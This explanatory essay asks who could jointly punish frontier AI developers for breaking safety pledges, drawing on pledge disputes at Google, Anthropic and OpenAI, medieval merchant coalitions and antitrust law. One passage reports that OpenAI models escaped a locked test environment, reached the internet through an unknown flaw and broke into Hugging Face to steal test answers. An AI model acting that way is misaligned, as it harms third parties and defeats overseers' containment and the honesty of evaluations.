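# Who could carry out coordinated sanctions against AI developers that break safety pledges

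## What have AI developers pledged, and what happens now when a pledge is broken?

Frontier developers are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 they have made safety pledges, which are public promises about how they will test their models, which safeguards they will use, what they will disclose and, in some cases, when they will stop. Most of these pledges set no penalty for breaking them. A sanction is a penalty that somebody imposes on a developer for breaking a pledge, usually by withholding business, insurance cover, labour or permission. Six groups could in principle impose one: customers, suppliers of computing power and capital, insurers, rival developers, governments and researchers.

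### What the companies promised

AI developers made their first large set of pledges in July 2023, when seven companies gave the White House eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the signers promised to attack their own models in search of dangerous abilities ("red-teaming"), to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect model weights, the trained numbers that a thief could use to run the model. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, to label AI-made sound and images, and to publish what their models can and cannot do. The last two commitments, to research social risks and to help with society's greatest challenges, are so broad that it is hard to say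 what would count as breaking them.

In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own rules for handling severe risks. Four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with such rules by December 2025.

These policies, usually called safety frameworks, mostly work by if-then rules. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has the capability, the developer adds the safeguards listed for that level. If it can't add them in time, it halts deployment or development. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight. These promises cost developers the most to keep, and most of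 the problems since have involved them. Laws in California and New York now require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but the developers still write the frameworks.

Complaints that a developer has gone back on its word cover three situations. If the developer breaks a pledge that is in force, there is a breach to punish. If it rewrites the pledge before the pledge would have constrained it, it has broken nothing, and critics have to object to the change itself. If the developer and its critics interpret the same clause differently, someone needs to decide what the clause means before punishment makes sense. There is a possible example of each from February 2026, though none fits exactly.

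### Google: an apparent breach

Google DeepMind's framework commits the company to new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released a new version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model spends more effort on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. This account comes from Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks these policies and is itself the accuser.

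The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When pressed again, Google said that it had run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

Google's own documents contain evidence for both answers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Deep Think as an optional setting of that model, which fits the first answer. But a week after the update, the company released a successor with its own safety document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Google said the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the successor had first appeared in Deep Think the week before. If that is right, users had a new frontier model for a week while Google pointed to tests of the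 old one.

Even so, it isn't certain that Google broke a pledge. If it ran the extra evaluations before launch, it may have kept its promise to evaluate and only published late, but outsiders cannot tell whether it ran them. Gallagher records no consequence beyond the watchdog's write-up. In April, Google issued a new version of the rules, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

Missing paperwork is easier to establish. In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although public reporting was one of the White House commitments. Google told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that the card was "forthcoming", but a week later it still hadn't published one. xAI's case should be the clearest, because its threshold was a number, but xAI left open which models the threshold covered. According to Gallagher, its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying any model that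 lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company said the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

The undisputed breaches are very minor ones that a developer reported itself. Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) still includes an October 2024 admission that the company had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had skipped some basic testing techniques in others. Anthropic responded to the delay by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

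### Anthropic: a rewrite

Anthropic published the first of the safety frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Its best-known promise was that if a model reached a dangerous level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and deployment until they were. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the reason. Risk depends on what all developers do. If one pauses while the rest carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. So the policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the more demanding safeguards are now only recommendations. Anthropic kept its existing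 protections and added regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". It still promises to delay when it has a clear lead, or when every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong case that its own risks are contained.

Read literally, the pledge was not broken. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so no pause was due. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out that the policy had always allowed for amendment, but granted that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund found that since the second version a footnote had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent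 ones. They also thought that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firmer, and had failed to correct them.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to accept it. They argue mainly that an honest weak promise is better than a strong one the company wouldn't keep, particularly because the strong one gives the company a reason to deceive itself. Karnofsky, whom Gallagher quotes, wrote of "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", but denied that Anthropic had given in to it. Against the change, Williams and Freund note that under the old promise, deploying an unsafe model would have done more damage to the company's reputation, and that governments could hardly have ignored a real pause. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse.

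A developer that may amend its pledge at any time never has to break it, so a sanction aimed only at breaches would have missed the largest retreat of the year. To amend its pledge, Anthropic needs only the approval of its board, after consulting a separate trust, and must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions between April and July. Some were clarifications, and at least one tightened outside review.

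Criticism and some loss of trust followed. Neither Williams and Freund nor Gallagher names a customer, investor or supplier that left over it, and Gallagher puts Anthropic's annualised revenue that spring at nearly $20 billion. The section on researchers discusses whether safety staff leave over such things.

### OpenAI: a dispute about wording

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first launch at the "High" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the OpenAI counterpart of Anthropic's policy. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but could not rule it out. OpenAI and its critics disagreed over what the High level requires. Critics read the framework as requiring special safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work, for any High model that OpenAI uses heavily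 inside the company. OpenAI had not put the full set of these safeguards in place.

OpenAI raised the matter itself in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only when High cyber capability came together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The Midas Project accused the company of breaking its own rules. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the model had shown no such autonomy on the available tests and that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher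 cites two more outside readers, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, who reached the same view.

OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing its reading at launch, before anyone had accused it, but the evidence for that reading is fairly thin. In the same document, OpenAI conceded that it has no robust way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxies. It also conceded that it monitors internal use only after the fact, and that this monitoring would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report. Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it reported, had watched the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. That makes the confident "no" harder to accept, though it doesn't prove autonomy in OpenAI's sense, since experts were directing the work.

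The accusation led to news coverage and a denial. California's attorney general, who could fine a developer for not following its own framework, would not say whether there was an investigation.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped a locked test environment, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test. OpenAI had promised that if a model reached "Critical", the top level in its framework, it would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. Several experts told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, that the models seemed to have reached that level. Tyler Johnston, the head of the Midas Project, thought so too, but acknowledged that the definition was open to argument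 because it refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and nobody outside OpenAI knew how severe these were. When asked whether the models had reached "Critical", OpenAI didn't answer and promised a technical report.

In August OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that a system named Astra had come near the critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that new monitoring would add about 20% computing overhead. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, reported that OpenAI had also paused some frontier training after determining that Astra may have reached the threshold.

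This is the best evidence that an unenforced pledge can still change what a developer does. The developer stopped part of its work because of its own red line, though no outside body ordered it to. But the company alone decided when the line applied, how much training to stop, and what the next version of the line would be.

### How well companies keep their word overall

Individual scandals might mislead, so broader counts are useful. Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and gave a company a point for each indicator that its public documents up to the end of 2024 showed it had met. Two team members separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on about three-quarters of them. The whole team then settled the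 rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. (The results section gives this average as 22.9%, which is inconsistent with the company scores around it.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government. The 92% average for labelling AI-made content is partly inflated, because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically.

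A company could score zero in this study without breaking a commitment. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could protect its model weights well, disclose nothing about it and get a zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and partly blame the design of the commitments, because the White House set up no way to monitor whether companies kept them.

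For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They used evidence up to 3 June, before the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if they approached a danger threshold. They ranked Anthropic first but urged it to reverse its February change.

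The two exercises don't show a trend, because they used different standards. Wang and colleagues checked companies against their own promises, while the index's reviewers grade them against what they consider good practice, with weights each reviewer chooses. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* adds that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its worries. Mistral complained that the method penalises developers that release their models openly. These are fair reasons to discount the letter grades, but they matter less for the finding on pause promises, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new policies.

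### Nobody to declare a breach

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. The test requires that outsiders can see what an organisation does, that a competent body can make it explain itself, and that the same body can impose consequences. In all three February cases, outsiders saw some of what the companies did, and the companies explained themselves to journalists and a watchdog, but not to anyone with the authority to rule on their conduct.

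Each company's own staff interpret its pledges. At Anthropic, a designated executive makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Staff can report suspected violations, and a third party reviews compliance about once a year, but only for procedure, not substance. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group gives its view, but the company's leaders can override it, a power the Future of Life Institute wants removed. The institute also found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' consent.

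Watchdogs outside the companies can accuse a developer of breaking a pledge, but they can't inspect the company to find out. Professional auditors might do better. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent firms with deep access to confidential material check developers' safety claims, much as accountants check financial ones. It describes four levels of assurance. The lowest is roughly the best that anyone does today, and the top two, where an auditor could begin to rule out serious deception by the company, are not yet feasible. Most outside assessments still rest on public information. In 2026 the heads of the leading companies began to speak in favour of a possible joint pause, but they have left open who would decide when to pause.

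This gap matters more for a group than for a single critic, who can act on their own reading of a framework. Before a group can act together, its members must learn of the breach, agree that it is one, and know that the others agree. More disclosure would have helped in Google's case, where outsiders didn't know which tests the company had run or when. It would have done little in the February dispute over OpenAI's coding model, because both sides were reading the same published framework and disagreed about what it required.

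## What made joint punishment work among medieval merchants?

Economists often cite the Maghribi traders as an example of a group that punished cheats without a regulator. They were Jewish merchants from the Muslim west (Sicily, Spain and North Africa west of Egypt), and by the eleventh century they traded across the whole Mediterranean. Almost everything we know about them comes from the Cairo Geniza, a storeroom in an Old Cairo synagogue where people left discarded papers that might contain the name of God. About 800 letters and other documents of eleventh-century merchants survive from this storeroom.

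A merchant in Old Cairo who wanted to sell flax in Palermo could sail there with it or ship it to an agent. The agent unloaded the cargo, paid customs and bribes, picked a buyer and sent back the money. This saved the merchant an expensive and dangerous journey, but he couldn't see what the agent did. The agent could claim that the flax had sold for less than it had, and keep the difference. A merchant who expected that would ship nothing, and both men would lose a profitable trade.

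A merchant could threaten never to rehire a dishonest agent, but that wouldn't worry an agent who could work for somebody else. The economist Avner Greif argued in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993) that the Maghribi traders solved this problem by forming a "coalition". Its members employed only one another as agents, and none would employ an agent who had cheated any member. If the cheat also traded on his own account, his agents could cheat him without damaging their reputations. Under this system, called multilateral punishment, everyone who might deal with the cheat punishes him, including people he never harmed.

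Greif argues that merchants sacrificed nothing by refusing to hire a known cheat, because he would cost more to employ. Without that extra cost, a merchant in Tunisia would have had no obvious reason to turn away a skilled agent who had robbed somebody in Cairo. The merchant had lost nothing in the robbery and would have preferred that others do the punishing.

### Why a known cheat costs more

Harbord (2006), in *Enforcing Cooperation Among Medieval Merchants*, restates Greif's model in a compact form. There are more agents than merchants, everyone lives for ever, and each merchant employs one agent at a time. The argument needs six quantities:

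- W is the wage that the merchant pays his agent each period.
- α is what the agent gets if he steals the goods instead.
- w is what an agent without a post earns each period by other means.
- h is the chance, each period, that an honest agent without a post finds one.
- τ is the chance that merchant and agent have to part at the end of a period although neither did anything wrong.
- δ is a number below 1 that measures how much a coin next period is worth today.

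An agent who steals takes α now and loses his post. Nobody else will hire him, so he earns w in every later period. Altogether, cheating is worth

α + δw/(1 − δ).

Call V the value to an honest agent of having a post, and U the value of being honest but out of work. An agent with a post gets his wage now, and next period he either still has the post or has lost it through no fault of his own:

V = W + δ(1 − τ)V + δτU.

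An honest agent without a post either finds one or earns w and tries again:

U = hV + (1 − h)(w + δU).

The agent stays honest if V is at least as large as the value of cheating. A merchant has no reason to pay more than this takes, so he offers the wage that makes the two equal:

W = [1 − δ(1 − τ) − δτH] × [α + δw/(1 − δ)] − δτPw,

where H = h/(1 − δ(1 − h)) and P = (1 − h)/(1 − δ(1 − h)).

The wage needed to keep an agent honest rises if there is more to steal, if jobs often end for reasons other than cheating, or if agents earn well when no merchant employs them. It falls if agents care more about the future or if honest agents find new work quickly. A merchant would have to pay a known cheat more than an honest agent to keep him from stealing, because no one else would hire the cheat afterwards.

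Suppose there are 100 merchants and 120 agents, and one post in five ends each period. Twenty posts open and 40 agents want them (20 who were already idle and 20 who just lost posts), so h is 0.5. Let δ be 0.9, let an idle agent earn 1 per period, and let a thief get 10. Stealing is then worth 10 now plus 9 from all later idle periods, or 19. The formula gives a wage of 2.05 for an honest agent and 3.52 for a known cheat.

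The merchant has to pay a cheat 1.47 more than an honest man because the cheat has worse prospects if he loses his post through no fault of his own. Either man needs a post worth 19 before he will resist stealing. The honest man's prospects out of work are still worth 18.2, because he will soon find another merchant, while the cheat's are worth only 10.

Even a merchant who has never been cheated therefore prefers to hire an honest agent. If the trade yields 12 per period before wages, he keeps 9.95 with an honest agent and 8.48 with one who has cheated. He avoids the cheat to save money, and in doing so carries out the group's punishment.

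The threat of joint punishment also lowers the wage needed to keep agents honest. If merchants ignored what an agent had done to others, a thief could find new work as easily as anyone else. By the same equations, a merchant would then have to pay an agent 6.76 to keep him honest, leaving 5.24 for himself. A merchant who could make 6 without an agent would not hire one.

The model assumes that posts sometimes end without a theft. If they never did (τ = 0), honest agents and cheats would both cost 1.9, and merchants would have no reason to prefer one to the other. The model also assumes that enough honest agents are looking for work. A merchant who could find only a cheat would hire him, since he would make 8.48 with the cheat and only 6 alone.

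Harbord also points out that Greif explains why other merchants won't hire an agent who cheated, but doesn't explain well why the victim should fire him. If changing agents costs anything and nobody else saw the theft, the victim does better to keep the agent. Agents who foresee this will steal, and the arrangement fails.

Harbord took his remedy from Greif's own reports, in which the Maghribis shunned a cheat only until he had compensated his victim. In Harbord's version, the agent repays at least what he gained from the theft but less than he would lose from lifetime exclusion, so he prefers to pay and keeps his post. Compensation also handles mistakes better, because under permanent exclusion every false accusation removes an honest agent, until too few are left for the threat to work. But compensation tempts merchants to invent thefts, and Harbord thinks this may be why the Maghribis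 let anyone cheat a merchant who had himself been accused of cheating.

### Did the Maghribis really do this?

In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) reexamined the published letters and concluded that no such coalition had existed. They pointed out that Maghribi traders registered partnerships before Jewish courts, had letters and accounts certified there, and sometimes took a dispute on to a Muslim judge. The traders also went into business with Muslims, who would hardly have feared exclusion from a Jewish traders' coalition.

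Edwards and Ogilvie also doubted that news travelled fast enough. Two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Accusations that did spread were often disbelieved, and the accused gave his own version of events. It is hard to see how traders from Spain to Constantinople could have shut out a cheat promptly or been sure they had the right man.

Edwards and Ogilvie reread the five cases that, by their count, were the only ones Greif had that might show a group punishing a merchant, rather than one merchant ceasing to deal with another. In one, a trader in Palermo wrote that an accusation against a man "worries all of us". Greif took this to mean that the writer would have to join a boycott. Edwards and Ogilvie replied that the accused was the merchants' official representative in the city, so his honesty naturally concerned everybody. In another, a trader complained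 that his creditors' letters had disgraced him, but the disgrace seems to have been confined to his own town and theirs.

The most detailed case is that of Abun ben Zedaka, a trader in Jerusalem who complained in a letter of 1055 that people were accusing him of taking a Maghribi's money. Greif wrote that merchants as far away as Sicily cut ties with him because of the accusation. Edwards and Ogilvie later found that only one correspondent, Naharay ben Nissim in Old Cairo, had stopped writing to him, and they found no mention of Sicily. The accusation had come up in a court as well as in gossip. Within four years Abun was doing business with Naharay again.

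Greif (2008) replied sharply four months later in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*. He counted 29 court papers in a published collection of 745 merchant documents. Only three of them (six on a generous reading) dealt with disputes between merchants and their agents, while thirteen concerned the estates of dead traders, which had to go through a court. He also estimated that about 75% of agency relations had no legal contract behind them. This figure is a proxy rather than a count, because it comes from a study by Goldberg that measured how much of the letters' text concerned each kind of relationship.

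Greif also answered the other points. He wrote that if letters were slow, courts would have suffered at least as much as merchants did. He argued that outsiders were rare, since two of the 97 traders associated with Naharay were Muslims. Edwards and Ogilvie had quoted a historian on one Maghribi's "whole army of Jewish and Muslim agents", but Greif checked the documents and found three Muslim names. He admitted that his 2006 book had presented one letter as being about an accusation of cheating, when it was most likely about a partner's poor results.

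Greif has the stronger argument about Abun's letter. According to him, his critics Edwards and Ogilvie left out 43 lines while saying that they quoted the letter in full. In those lines, Abun complains that another merchant wouldn't answer him, and reproaches Hayyim, the letter's recipient, for turning against a business associate before finding out more. Letters published later place Hayyim in Palermo, so the case does involve Sicily. In Greif's translation, Abun excuses Naharay's silence because Naharay "does not want to risk the public exposure of an answer". Edwards and Ogilvie think Naharay feared only censure in Abun's reply, which would make it a private quarrel. If Greif's reading is right, Naharay avoided Abun because other merchants would notice if he didn't. That is multilateral punishment of a sort, although Naharay was worried about his reputation and not about wages.

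Greif's counts are not decisive. He explains the shortage of documented boycotts by saying that people seldom have to carry out a threat that works, but lawsuits could be rare for the same reason. Few agents would end up in court if the courts were useless or if agents feared them. Better evidence is that in a third of the partnership contracts for long-distance trade, merchants gave up the right to challenge their agent in court, which they would probably not have done if they relied on the courts.

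The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Greif accepts that Abun's letter doesn't show punishment by the entire community. Edwards and Ogilvie accept that the Maghribis used some collective punishment, which they compare to American businessmen of the 1950s and 60s trading stories about bad suppliers at the country club. The evidence therefore supports a looser form of punishment than the one in Greif's model. A merchant's bad reputation reached people outside the quarrel, some of them avoided him, and he minded. Nobody has produced a case in which the whole group shut out a cheat. The model is still useful for working out when joining a punishment is in a merchant's interest, whether or not the Maghribis followed it.

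In one of the five cases, Yahya ben Musa, a trader in Tunisia, wrote in 1040 that people had been making accusations against him since his father's death. Those who owed his father money started withholding it only after a power of attorney against him arrived from Egypt. A judge then looked into the matter and, as Yahya put it, "stopped the affair". Edwards and Ogilvie count this against Greif, because the informal punishment depended on the legal system. The case also shows how a court can help a group that does its own punishing, though neither side dwells on this. The traders acted once a formal document had given them all the same information, and they apparently stopped once somebody they trusted had ruled. Critics of AI developers have no equivalent document or judge.

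### Embargoes, and the traders who break them

Merchants could replace the agent in Palermo with one of many others, but a king or a trading city had no close substitute and so was harder to punish. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast analysed this problem in 1994, and the chapter *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* in Greif's later book sets out the argument and the history.

A ruler who wants trade promises foreign merchants that they and their goods will be safe. Once they have come, he can rob them, or look away while his subjects do it. Suppose each merchant threatens to stay away if he is robbed. While there is little trade, the ruler values the taxes that each merchant pays. As trade grows, each additional merchant adds less, and at the volume that yields the greatest total gain, the last one adds almost nothing. The ruler can then rob that merchant and lose almost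 nothing when he stays away. Even if the victim's friends leave with him, the ruler loses too little to be deterred, as long as the number who leave is proportional to the number robbed.

To punish a ruler jointly, many merchants had to leave at once, including some he had treated well. This could happen without a formal organisation. Around 1050 the ruler of Sicily charged the Maghribi merchants a 10% tariff instead of the 5% that Islamic law specified. They sent their goods to Tunisia, and after a year he dropped the extra tax. This is probably the best evidence that the Maghribis could act together. But the tax hit them as a group, so they weren't punishing him on somebody else's behalf.

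A cleverer ruler robs some merchants and protects the rest. Those he protects would rather stay, and an embargo gives them more reason to. Once most merchants have left, the ruler badly needs those who remain, so they can expect him to offer good terms and honour them. This reward for ignoring the embargo can make it fail, so Greif, Milgrom and Weingast concluded that merchants needed an organisation that could both call an embargo and punish members who ignored it.

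German merchants in Bruges learned over about eighty years that an embargo can fail if some of their countrymen are free to ignore it. They belonged to a Kontor, an association of Germans trading in a foreign city. In 1280, after repeated abuses, they and most of the other foreign merchants moved their business to the nearby town of Aardenburg. Two years later Bruges signed a new agreement. The city then respected the rights of other foreign merchants, including the well-organised Italians and Spaniards, but ignored its promises to the Germans. According to the chapter, this was because the Kontor controlled only the Germans who were in Bruges at the time, so any other German could come and trade there during an embargo.

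In 1284 Norwegians plundered a German ship, and a group of German towns stopped sending Norway grain and beer. They put ships in the Danish Straits to catch smugglers, and a famine forced the Norwegians to make amends. Bremen had refused to take part, so the other towns shut its merchants out of every Kontor (the Germans' trading posts abroad). It was the first time they had managed to expel a town from the group. When the Germans next left Bruges, from 1307 to 1309, no other merchants left with them, and this time Bruges kept the agreement that followed.

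The clearest test came in 1358, when the towns, by now organised as the Hansa, declared another embargo of Bruges and threatened to permanently exclude any town or person who broke it. Bruges offered special privileges to Cologne, a member, and Kampen, a non-member. Kampen accepted but Cologne refused, and Bruges came to terms in 1360.

A merchant who defied a joint punishment abroad could be expelled from his guild and lose his living at home, because guilds often controlled retail trade in their home towns and their members were exempt from tolls. Merchant organisations also watched their members closely. In 1343, while Genoa had an embargo on the Persian city of Tabriz, a Genoese merchant named Tommaso Gentile fell ill on the way to China and took the shortest road home, which ran through Tabriz. His father had to explain this to Genoa's board of overseas trade, which acquitted Tommaso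 because illness had forced him to go that way and he had carried no goods.

In 1344 Tabriz's ruler, who had already broken one promise to the Genoese, promised to repay what he had taken and to treat them well. In return, Genoa lifted its embargo and so gave up its leverage. Its merchants hurried back, and the locals robbed them again and killed many of them.

Theorists disagree about whether guilds had to punish their members. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011) reworked the guilds' strategy in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* and found that a guild had to be able to limit its membership but needed no internal enforcement. The Hansa apparently thought it needed penalties, since it expelled one town and threatened all the others.

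After 1360 the Hansa went on calling embargoes, but the disputes seem to have been about trading privileges and no longer about safety. *Social Capital and Collusion* traces much of economists' admiration for merchant guilds to the 1994 model, and treats the guilds as a case of collusion instead. Greif's chapter replies to the view that guilds were simply cartels by arguing that powerful rulers helped foreign merchants set them up, which would be odd if the rulers got only worse terms in return. That is a fair point about why guilds began, but it is less reassuring about what they did later, because merchants who can punish a ruler for theft can also punish him for refusing them a favour.

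### Five tests for a coalition against AI developers

Leverage, shared knowledge of the breach, private interest in punishing, cohesion and aim all mattered when medieval merchants punished jointly. These factors can also help us judge whether customers, insurers or anyone else could form a sanctioning coalition (a group whose members impose a sanction together) against a frontier developer.

Leverage is how much a developer would lose if the coalition withheld what it supplies. Norway gave in because it ran out of food. In the worked example, exclusion cuts an idle agent's prospects from 18.2 to 10, which is more than enough to keep him honest. The group's leverage over a real Maghribi agent was weaker, though still moderate, because he could look for work outside the group and the shunning might not last.

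To punish a cheat jointly, merchants needed shared knowledge of the breach, the kind of common verdict that was missing when critics accused Google and OpenAI in February. In 1261 merchants from five Flemish-trading towns agreed to boycott any English wool seller who cheated one of them and refused to make amends, and they appointed one man in each town to judge complaints. The Maghribis had this shared knowledge only in part. They relied on letters, which arrived late and contradicted one another, and Yahya's case suggests that they did better when a court was involved.

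Members have a private interest in punishing when taking part benefits each of them, or at least does them little harm. Greif's model is strongest on this point, because each merchant saves on wages by avoiding a cheat. The historical support is thinner, since the letters in dispute are about honour, debts and shared profits. They do show a merchant who might have lost standing by answering Abun, which would also have given him a private interest in taking part.

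This may be the hardest of the five for AI. An agent who had robbed one merchant was riskier for the next one to hire. But if a developer skips a promised safety evaluation, its model may do the same work for its customers at the same price as before. Any harm falls mostly on other people. A group would then need another reason to punish the developer, such as legal liability, or customers and staff of its own who care about the broken pledge.

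Cohesion is whether members keep to a sanction when the developer offers them terms to drop it. Merchants boycotting a dishonest agent needed no enforcement to stay together, at least in theory. In the model, a known cheat might offer to work for less than 3.52, but he would steal at that wage, so no sensible merchant would hire him. Bruges, however, could make attractive offers and keep them, so the Hansa held Cologne to the sanction by threatening to expel it. A modern coalition might penalize members that break ranks, or use threshold pledges, which bind only once enough others have made them.

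The remaining question is whether the coalition would punish developers for breaking safety pledges or for something else. The Maghribis seem to have punished mostly people they believed had taken money, although it isn't clear whether Abun's trouble was over trade or an inheritance. The Hansa's reasons for imposing sanctions shifted as its power grew. The same could easily happen with a coalition of AI companies or governments, which might use a safety complaint against a competitor or a developer that had refused it something.

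The main difference between the Maghribis' situation and the present one is that the Maghribis could replace their agents. Greif's model starts with more agents than merchants, so a merchant who fires a cheat can hire an honest replacement. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and four of them have already backed away from promises to pause. A customer that refused to deal with any developer that had broken a promise might have nobody left to buy from. In the worked example, a merchant who can't find an honest agent hires the cheat, because doing so earns him 8.48 rather than 6. Once merchants do this regularly, agents learn that cheats can still find work, and the wage needed to keep them honest rises towards 6.76, the level at which trade stops.

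For most customers, then, a frontier developer is more like Bruges than like an agent in Palermo. It has so many customers that losing one would hardly matter, and if most of them left, it could offer the rest excellent terms. The comparison fits suppliers of computing power less well, since there are few of them and losing even one might hurt a developer badly. The German merchants did eventually get Bruges to keep its word, but only in 1309, after they had learned to punish Bremen.

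## When is it legal for companies to agree to stop dealing with a developer?

Modern competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, would forbid much of what the German towns did to Bruges and Bremen. A company acting on its own may usually refuse to deal with a developer for almost any reason. If several companies agree to refuse, they form a group boycott, and all of them may be breaking the law even though each could have refused alone.

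The law makes this distinction because competition depends on firms deciding separately. If one cloud provider turns a developer away, its competitors have a reason to take the business, but if they have all agreed to refuse, the developer has nowhere to go. Companies could use the same kind of agreement against a rival simply for charging low prices. The main US statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, therefore prohibits any "combination" or "conspiracy" in restraint of trade. A business harmed by one can sue for three times its losses. Since a frontier developer's revenue runs to billions of dollars, companies that joined a boycott would risk very large damages to enforce a promise that wasn't made to them.

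### Which boycotts US courts condemn outright

In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court held that group boycotts are illegal by their nature, however small the victim and whether or not prices rise. George Klor sold televisions and refrigerators in San Francisco, next door to a branch of the department store chain Broadway-Hale. He alleged that the chain had got ten manufacturers and their distributors, including General Electric and RCA, to refuse to supply him or to supply him only on bad terms. The companies didn't dispute this, and the Court rejected their defence that the public had lost nothing because hundreds of other shops sold appliances.

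Lawyers call this the *per se* rule. Once a plaintiff proves the agreement, the court doesn't ask whether it did any harm. For most other agreements, courts use the "rule of reason" and weigh the actual effects on competition.

The U.S. Supreme Court moved some boycotts into the second category in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985). About 100 office-supply shops jointly owned a wholesaler, and they expelled one member without a reason, a warning or a hearing. The expelled shop could still buy there but lost its yearly rebate of about $10,000. The justices refused to condemn the expulsion outright. In the boycotts they had condemned that way before, firms had generally been trying to disadvantage a competitor. The boycotters often cut off something the victim needed to compete, frequently dominated their market, and generally had no plausible argument that the refusal made the market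 work better. A boycott can be illegal *per se* without all of these features, but a shop expelled from a buying cooperative must show at least that the cooperative has market power or controls something essential for the expulsion to be treated that way. A mutual insurer that expelled a developer might face a similar test.

A sanctioning coalition's legal risk tends to rise with its leverage. Developers can't compete without computing power, and some of the companies that supply it also build their own models. An agreement among suppliers to cut off a developer would look much like the boycotts that courts condemn outright. A few dozen hospitals that agreed to stop using a model would face less legal risk, but their leaving would have little effect on the developer.

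### The dressmakers who punished copying

American dressmakers once formed a group much like a sanctioning coalition, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against it in *Fashion Originators' Guild of America, Inc., et al. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941). The Guild's members objected to manufacturers who copied their designs and sold the copies for less. They called this "style piracy" and thought it immoral, but neither copyright nor patents protected the designs. So the members set up their own scheme to punish copying, which the ruling describes in detail.

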